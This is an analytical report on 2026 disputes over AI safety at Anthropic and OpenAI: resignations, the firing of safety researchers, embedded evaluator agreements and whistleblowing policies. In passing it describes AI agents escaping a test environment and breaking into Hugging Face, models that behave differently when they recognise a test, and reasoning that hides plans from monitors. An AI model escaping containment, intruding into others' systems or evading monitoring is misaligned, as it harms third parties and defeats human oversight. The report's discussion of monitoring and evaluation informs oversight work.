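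A company's silence about an employee's post changes how people read the post, though it does not make the post an official statement. Hubinger wrote "we" when he described the lack of a plan and "I personally" when he gave his estimate, so readers had some reason to take the first as Anthropic's position and the second as his own. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, did not separate company positions from personal views. He described both Hubinger and Marks as "representatives of an American company" who were admitting to building a weapon, although Marks had written that he was not speaking for Anthropic.

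Readers also cannot tell from a post whether the company saw it first. Joe Carlsmith (2025), speaking only for himself in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, mentioned that he had shown the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. Hubinger may or may not have done the same. If he did, and Anthropic allowed the post, the company's silence would be more significant.

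Removing the post would have achieved little, since newspapers had already quoted it, and would have suggested that Anthropic's official statements left out what its experts believed. But with the post still up, Anthropic could no longer claim to have a plan without explaining why its head of alignment science had said otherwise. The company's official language moved in a similar direction, with its share prospectus warning investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one was less specific than Hubinger's.

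Seeing two colleagues say something alarming and keep their jobs probably made other employees less afraid to speak out. But both had also defended Anthropic or their reasons for working there, and their chief executive soon said that he largely agreed with them. Anthropic's tolerance of dissent would face a harder test if a current employee accused the company of something its leaders denied.

### Amodei's response

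Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," according to paddo. On 13 September he told CBS News, "We need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). He also published an essay that weekend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One reason was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. He agreed with Coxon that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom", and he proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry.

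Amodei and Coxon disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast", while Coxon was prepared to stop it for a time. Amodei also argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Coxon had heard that argument at work and rejected it. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead.

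Despite the timing, Coxon probably did not prompt the essay, though he may have hastened it or made it more prominent. Amodei described a change of mind that had taken months, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for something similar in July.

Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the effects of commercial pressure but objected to letting the industry police itself. He wrote that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell its shares.

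Amodei was less direct on television. In an interview that month, Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not primarily about Anthropic. Coxon publicly disagreed almost immediately. So8res was writing to criticise Anthropic, but Coxon's original thread supports him. It opened by saying that neither company was acting responsibly, and Anthropic, from which he had just resigned, was one of the two. Amodei could have accurately said that Coxon had not accused Anthropic of cutting corners so far, but Coxon objected to the race itself, in which Anthropic was a leading competitor.

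### The Pacing the Frontier petition

More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the July petition, Pacing the Frontier. They asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. By one count, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, about four times as many as had signed the February joint letter on military uses of AI. Marks, who signed the petition, wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely.

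This letter was easier for staff to sign than most earlier ones. It did not accuse any particular employer of wrongdoing or ask one company to give up business that a rival would then take. Both researchers who thought a slowdown was needed immediately and those who only wanted the option later could sign it. That helps explain the number of signatures, but it also means they do not show how many people shared Coxon's view that the companies were already behaving irresponsibly.

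The petition was also easier for managers to handle than a demand to cancel a contract. Amodei could adopt its main idea in September, and Altman and Musk could praise it, while their companies went on competing. Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies had paused some training while they investigated incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Nolan thought growing concern among staff was part of the reason for the pauses, though the incidents alone gave the companies enough reason.

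### The backlash

People who warned about AI soon came under attack. Two days after the thread, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Later in September, President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". Around the same time, the White House shared a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", a reference to the philanthropic movement from which Anthropic had recruited many early employees.

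Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to trace where the attacks came from. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking the third-party evaluator METR. All nine had existed before but became much more frequent just after Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry, including Leading the Future, the super PAC Greg Brockman had helped fund, and its backer Andreessen Horowitz.

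Johnston took this as a sign of an organised campaign. His data show that people with an interest in avoiding regulation were prominent in the backlash, but not that they coordinated it. A resignation that over 100 million people might have seen would have drawn a burst of criticism even without coordination. He also picked the accounts because they made these attacks, so they cannot show what a typical critic was like. He acknowledged that some had no known industry ties and that safety groups are well funded too. Johnston was not a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, which OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025.

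Other critics addressed what Coxon had written. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon left the public frightened without saying what anyone should do. Coxon had suggested pacing agreements and a temporary ban, but these were steps for companies and governments and offered ordinary readers little. Newport doubted that current AI agents could become superintelligent. He thought the real danger came from a narrow class of systems that run for days unsupervised, with hacking tools and few restrictions, and that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. If Newport is right, Coxon overstated the long-term risk and proposed a broader remedy than the problem needs.

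The critics did not end discussion of the subject, whatever their motives. Johnston cited polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the previous year. But people who spoke up could now expect questions about their politics and their friends as well as their evidence.

### Other public exits in 2026

Coxon was not the first researcher to leave publicly that year. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in mid-February that several had left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and "a whole series of interconnected crises". Gizmodo found the threat he described vague and mostly undefined. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that she had resigned over the introduction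 of advertising in ChatGPT, because users had confided in it and advertisers could exploit what they revealed.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his departure in The Atlantic at the beginning of October. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, Constantin (2026) quoted his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thought had become too dangerous. He wanted AI companies to copy the nuclear industry's slow planning and layers of backup, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

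Robinson's criticism was the easiest of these for a company to act on, because he named a failure, OpenAI's inability to contain its agents during testing, and pointed to an industry with a known method of preventing such failures. Coxon's criticism was much broader and reached far more people, surely in part because serving colleagues backed him. None of the other critics is known to have had such backing on the same scale.

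### The split reported in November

On 24 November Axios published an article based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The New Voice of Ukraine summarised it. Rank-and-file researchers and executives were divided over how fast AI should develop and whether people could keep control of it. Some interviewees were confident that people could control even far more capable models. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models for now. They worried most about unreleased models, which are usually more capable than the public ones, and about models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, had warned in September that models were getting better at telling when someone was watching them.

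If Marks was right that concern rises with seniority, it is too simple to describe the dispute as one between worried researchers and confident executives. Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, and Hubinger, who ran a research programme, had stayed. The disagreement seems to be mainly about whether a company that believes AI is dangerous should keep training models while its rivals do, and less about how dangerous AI is. Executives also answer to investors, and from 19 November Anthropic's investors included the general public.

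Four days after the Axios article, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a similar strain inside the company. Three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. Anthropic had also lost allies outside the company. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Some of them may have meant that it was ahead of other companies rather than more careless.

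On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on AI that builds better AI without human direction. Coxon spoke to them. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about such systems while racing to build them first. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained "true to our vision" of putting safety and people at the centre of its work.

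### What Anthropic changed

At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said it had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

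The delay can achieve only so much because smaller-scale research continued. Researchers can keep finding better training methods during the delay and use them when the large run starts in January. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Critics had already argued that Anthropic's other decisions pointed the opposite way. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode published a list of these decisions, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced it with Amodei's reply. Calvin mentioned deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He objected that Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for the safeguards its models need, and dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show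 that the risks were under control. He also criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

Amodei thanked Calvin for the criticism and admitted some mistakes, including over the draft bill. He said the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and defended the policy changes by saying the company needed flexibility. He offered his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, such as supporting California's SB 53, applying strict filters against biological weapons, and refusing the Pentagon's terms. He argued that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards when it is at the frontier.

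*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) accepted part of that argument, saying that Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. It described Anthropic's actual strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. It predicted that the lead would last less than a month, leaving little time for that research. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could be the best of the available companies and still fall short of what the situation required.

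The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some time without waiting for its rivals, which is more than Coxon's account of people "locked in a race" suggests. But the company chose the length itself and can end the delay when it likes, whereas the commitment it had dropped was meant to bind it in advance. Amodei's second essay asked for legislation that would bind every developer. Its proposals, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included a speed limit to prevent fully self-improving AI and outside evaluators working inside the companies with employee-like access. If Congress passed such a law, the public would depend less on people like Coxon and Hubinger to learn what the companies' own experts fear.

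## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

Three weeks after Coxon chose to leave Anthropic, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who dispute its reasons. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarises the first report, which The Wall Street Journal published on 1 October. According to the Journal, OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had gone beyond their jobs.

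### What the three worked on

Korbak and Balesni both studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second program can read that text and may catch a model planning to cheat. Monitorability declines if a model's written reasoning stops reflecting what it does, or if developers build models that reason in a form nobody can read.

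The three described their careers in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he helped write the company's safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had dropped in its Astra models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and continued similar work at OpenAI. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped run the programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the July petition used.

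All three had publicly criticised the direction of AI development. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) collected their posts from September. Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, and Wang warned about "speeding towards" AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In March, Wang had also questioned the wording of OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Tech Times UK found no report connecting the September posts with the dismissals.

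### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test environment and were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to examine its records, and they published their findings in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credited their report with revealing the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved, though the evaluators called the investigation "brief".

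Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Outsiders with a few days' access depend heavily on such a contact because they don't know which records exist or what the company's internal names mean. The contact must decide many times a day how much to explain.

### The two accounts

OpenAI first told the news agency AFP that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote on X that it had parted ways with them after "a thorough investigation", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company denied the dismissals were "about safety concerns or speaking out" and said it could not do its work without a high degree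 of trust.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also described a pattern of misconduct to Fortune. Forlini (2026) noted in Fortune's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

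OpenAI has therefore published one general accusation against all three. The individual reasons in the table come from the researchers' letter and their posts on X.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. The company told him this in person, with no details and nothing in writing. | Talking to METR was his job. He made every effort to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood, while the company was still working them out. |
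| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email. | She had permission, for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT failed to do so. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. | He never shared any. His work on commitments between companies required contact with outsiders. He kept his managers informed, discussed the work with directors and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. |

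Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and invited OpenAI to send the three any specific concerns in writing. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

Wang's case differs from the other two because the reason she reports has nothing to do with outside evaluators. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her over a mistaken click that she herself reported, when it could have just removed her access. That would be so harsh that either she has left something out or OpenAI had another motive. The company's remark that the three broke its policies "more than once" points to the first explanation, but it is unclear whether each of them did so more than once or the company was counting violations across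 the group.

The disagreement over Korbak and Balesni is largely about permission. Both agree that they talked to outside safety organisations, but say their jobs required it. OpenAI could accept this and still object to what they told people or how they sent the information.

### The Signal chats and the alleged leaks

Later in October, press reports gave a more specific explanation for the dismissals. According to these reports, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

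Signal's disappearing messages are deleted from both people's phones after a set time. People who discuss sensitive subjects often use the setting to limit what someone could learn from a stolen phone, but it would suit someone leaking secrets just as well. The setting also removes evidence that could have cleared the three researchers. Unless somebody kept copies, the researchers can't now show exactly what they told Greenblatt, and neither can OpenAI.

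A company facing lawsuits and government inquiries has good reason to preserve its staff's work messages, so using such a chat for work could break a policy even if nobody sent anything secret. OpenAI's first statement fits this reading, since it accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures" and did not say that a secret had reached anyone. The three could then be right that they never gave confidential information to an outsider, even if they broke OpenAI's rules as the company claims. Dismissal would still be a severe penalty if their only violation was using the wrong app for work messages.

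The Free Press Journal also reported that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. No public information links the three researchers to that case, but it may have made the company less forgiving of breaches of confidentiality.

They also denied being the source of an article in The Information on 1 September about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argued they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on their view of the article's effect, and another safety researcher might have expected publicity to help. They had also heard a rumour about a shared "board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

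OpenAI has not published the messages or documents it objected to, the policies it applied, or the evidence that the three broke them. The public also does not know who made the final decision. To judge the dismissals, an outsider who had the messages would still need to know what Korbak's and Balesni's managers had allowed, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same.

OpenAI has some good reasons to say little. Employers seldom publish misconduct files, partly because a former employee might sue, and the company could not describe a leaked model design without leaking it further. These reasons do not explain why it would refuse to give Korbak a written explanation. It could also let an independent lawyer read the file and publish a short finding, much as its board did in 2024 after the dispute over Altman's dismissal.

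### Sharing information under unfinished rules

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a typical test, evaluators probe a model and report how it behaves. Investigating an incident requires much more from staff, because the evaluators read internal records and ask why the company did what it did. The three researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", while OpenAI called the policies "clear".

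OpenAI and the three researchers may have been thinking of different rules. The company had a general ban on giving its secrets to outsiders, and its written policy on raising concerns forbids "unauthorized disclosure to third parties". But that wording helps an employee only if someone has decided which disclosures are authorised, and the three described that part as unfinished.

Suppose an evaluator has six days to examine the records of a break-in by AI agents. On the second day, she notices that half of the agents wrote down almost no reasoning, and she suspects they were hiding their plans. But her contact at the company knows that those agents ran on an unreleased model that a new training method had made terse. He explains this in two sentences in the Signal chat they have used all week.

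His message could count as part of his duty, because the company appointed him to answer her questions, she has promised confidentiality, and without the explanation she might publish a false and alarming conclusion. It could also count as a breach, because the company agreed to show her only the records of the break-in, and he described one of its training methods on his own phone without asking a manager.

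He could have asked the company's lawyers first. But if they need two days for each question, and each question depends on the previous answer, she will get only three answers before her access ends. An investigation that short depends on people who are willing to take the risk of using their own judgement.

A few more facts would make the case easier to judge. Dismissing him would look arbitrary if his manager had been in the chat and never objected, but much fairer if the company had told him in writing the week before not to discuss training methods. It would also matter if he had sent the same two sentences to a friend at another safety group, who had no part in the investigation. There is no public evidence that Korbak sent a message like this one, and the published accounts do not show which of these situations his resembled.

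Balesni's work raised a similar difficulty. He was trying to get rival companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Companies can hardly agree not to build a certain kind of model without discussing what it is, and each may regard its own plans for such models as secret. He says that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. Their support would count strongly in his favour, but it would not necessarily mean he had permission to share every document he did.

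### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher over information sharing before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the two were accused of leaking information but could not establish what information. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK.

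Internal politics made the case harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman five months earlier. Aschenbrenner's tie to the losing side does not rule out a breach of confidentiality, but it may have made his managers less inclined to overlook one.

Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him over a memo he sent to the board about weak security, for which he had already received a warning. OpenAI cited a planning document he had shared with outside researchers, and told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

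Aschenbrenner's case most resembles Balesni's. Both men sent material to outsiders as part of safety work and say they first removed the sensitive details. OpenAI believed each had mishandled information and denied dismissing them over safety concerns. In both cases, an outsider would have to see the document to know whether the employee had removed enough.

Aschenbrenner could point to a particular document and an earlier warning, so the public at least knows what that argument was about. The 2026 dispute has no such document. But Korbak has a better defence than Aschenbrenner had, because OpenAI had invited METR in and made him its contact. Aschenbrenner is not known to have had a comparable assignment.

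The three also had more freedom to answer than Aschenbrenner, who left under the old exit terms a month before OpenAI withdrew them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter about a week after their dismissals and could discuss the company's conduct in it without the old threat to their vested equity.

Two episodes in two and a half years do not prove that OpenAI uses its information rules to remove critics. Safety staff talk to outside experts more than most employees do, so they will probably break such rules more often, and be dismissed for it more often, even if the company enforces the rules evenly. A fairer test would be whether OpenAI also dismisses engineers who describe unreleased work to investors or friends at other companies. OpenAI has not published the figures needed for that comparison.

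### The letter's recommendations and OpenAI's reply

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board, and to two other bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety at the company, and made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its public promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR or give evaluators less access.
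2. It should preserve its ability to monitor frontier models. As long as companies rely on monitoring for safety, the three wrote, they should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further.
3. It should continue to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and those outside. This included setting out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess".

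They also asked OpenAI to share the letter widely among its staff. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an independent investigation of their dismissals.

The replies that became public came from the company's management and press office. On Wednesday 7 October, the day before the letter appeared on X, a research leader sent staff a memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR without naming its author. The research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In a post on X two days later, OpenAI also accepted the recommendations and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

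OpenAI could easily agree to the recommendations, since Altman had already promised the first and few people would argue publicly against the other two. The second would be the hardest to follow. If a new design made a model more capable but harder to monitor, OpenAI would have to abandon or at least delay it, while its competitors might not. The third was for written rules, which OpenAI could have published with its reply to show that it was sincere.

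### Effects on the remaining staff

The three researchers warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect. They wrote that everyone at OpenAI would be left "guessing where the line is" if conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. On X, Wang told former colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next, without being told why".

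This is plausible, but the public evidence for it comes almost entirely from the three themselves. They knew the teams well and had probably heard from former colleagues, but they also had an interest in showing that OpenAI had harmed more than their own careers. Forlini described continuing debate inside the company, which suggests that some staff were still willing to argue about the dismissals, at least among themselves. People familiar with internal discussions also still gave interviews to Axios for its November article on divisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither example shows how many others had decided to keep quiet.

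A dismissal can silence other employees even if it was justified. Employees who know that a colleague was dismissed for giving away a model design can avoid doing the same. If they know only that the company mentioned "sensitive information", they have to guess which of their own conversations might count, and a cautious person will stop having most of them. OpenAI's refusal to give details therefore probably increased any chilling effect.

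Some evidence also points against a general campaign to punish critics. OpenAI is not known to have disciplined the employees who attacked the Pentagon contract under their own names or gave money to Brockman's political opponents, and hundreds of its staff had signed the July petition. But these cases involved opinions and donations, while Korbak and Balesni worked with people who had access to OpenAI's internal records. Employees could feel free to criticise the company on X and still be afraid to answer an evaluator's questions.

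The evaluators could provide better evidence by reporting whether employees had become slower to answer, asked for a lawyer to be present, or stopped talking to them informally. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

### The November agreements with evaluators

OpenAI did not end its work with METR. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations that study or test AI models. The agreements cover several kinds of work:

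- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitoring systems.
- Apollo will send six people to work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
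- Transluce will spend six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

This is good evidence against the fear that the dismissals would end OpenAI's relationship with METR. The other fear, that evaluators would get much narrower access than Altman had promised, is better supported. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but agreed that the terms fell short. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White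 House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

It is unclear whether the dismissals caused the narrower access. OpenAI had security reasons to limit what outsiders could see, and the four-month pilot may lead to broader access. But the company had just dismissed METR's main technical contact, and its managers were presumably thinking hard about what evaluators might learn from staff.

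Under the new terms, which Apollo described in posts that Mowshowitz reproduced, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable.

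For example, an engineer might tell an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week. The evaluator could look for records of the gap and, if she found them, publish that finding. If she found none, she would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the gap. If the company refused, her readers might learn that it had declined to confirm something, but not necessarily what the engineer had said.

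This protects OpenAI and the public against mistakes and office rumours, because one employee's memory cannot be published as fact without a check. It may also protect employees, who no longer have to decide alone whether a remark is fit to publish. But the company learns from a request for confirmation that somebody has talked. If only four people knew about the gap in monitoring, the engineer could be easy to identify. How frankly staff speak will depend on whether they believe OpenAI will leave such a person alone.

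The terms meet part of the researchers' request for written rules. OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing results, which a researcher in Korbak's position could consult in future. The protocols apply only to the embedded assessments, so contacts with other companies, such as Balesni's, would still need separate rules. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

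Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. This is the most useful concession for outsiders, who previously could not tell whether an evaluator had found no problem or had not been allowed to look, but it is weaker than a right to publish the finding.

### Questions from Congress

On 29 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers have said that the three were whistleblowers. OpenAI accuses them of breaking its rules on information. They deny disclosing anything confidential and say they were doing their jobs.

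The lawmakers sent 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would fill many of the gaps in the public record. A company is not obliged to reply to a letter from twenty members, but a committee can issue a subpoena.

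Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the letter, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left this out when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. Constantin reported that on the day of the October letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitoring systems, when run on a replay of the break-in, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

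If the Times's report is accurate, the two employees had identified a real weakness and raised it through the internal route that companies recommend, and the executives had overruled them. In that case, OpenAI cannot answer the lawmakers merely by pointing out that employees are free to object internally. The report does not show, however, that the company dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni for raising concerns.

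The lawmakers also wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, its pause in training and evaluating those models ended on 1 October, the day the dismissals became public and four weeks before the lawmakers wrote.

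## Internal reporting channels and the law on whistleblowing

Employees whose managers overrule a safety warning, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did before the Hugging Face break-in, can keep raising the concern inside the company or report it to the government. How safe this is for them depends on the company's written policy and, in California, on SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026.

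### What the companies have published

OpenAI first published its three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it in January 2026 with a 13-page version that also applies to contractors and interns. OpenAI separates misconduct, such as fraud or deliberately breaking a safety rule, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal department or the compliance team, and the company then investigates.

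OpenAI wants staff with a safety concern to talk to colleagues first. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that lets the team reply to anonymous reporters without learning who they are. The team consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in 2024 could delay a release. The team may also close the matter if it finds that the right people are already deciding it. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. A researcher who thinks a release is dangerous can therefore get someone to check that the decision-makers have enough information, but she gets a second decision only if the compliance team escalates her concern.

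The policy is also relevant to the October dismissals. Its examples of misconduct include improper system access and "using non-approved communication channels". The second example might cover the three researchers' Signal chats, though the policy does not list the approved channels.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. The policy still lacked an appeals procedure, a direct route to the board committee and any figures on how the system performs. AIWI also doubted that staff could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, because standard US contracts let the company dismiss them at will. It advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious, and passes on the National Whistleblower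 Center's warning that company lawyers who receive a complaint have to act in the company's interest.

Anthropic's published channel is narrower. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the company had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but had told the institute that it planned to share more. It then published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As AIWI describes it, employees, board members and apparently outside research partners can report a suspected breach anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the scaling policy. The 2024 version of the scaling policy called for complaints about that officer to go to the board.

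Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it has not published. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page mentions two more channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements.

Anthropic's anonymous channel is tied to its scaling policy, so the company can change what counts as a breach by rewriting the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, and the company has dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. An employee who thinks Anthropic should pause may therefore have no breach to report, while at OpenAI the same worry would count as a safety concern.

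AIWI wrote in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published whistleblowing policies, and none of them appears to have published one since.

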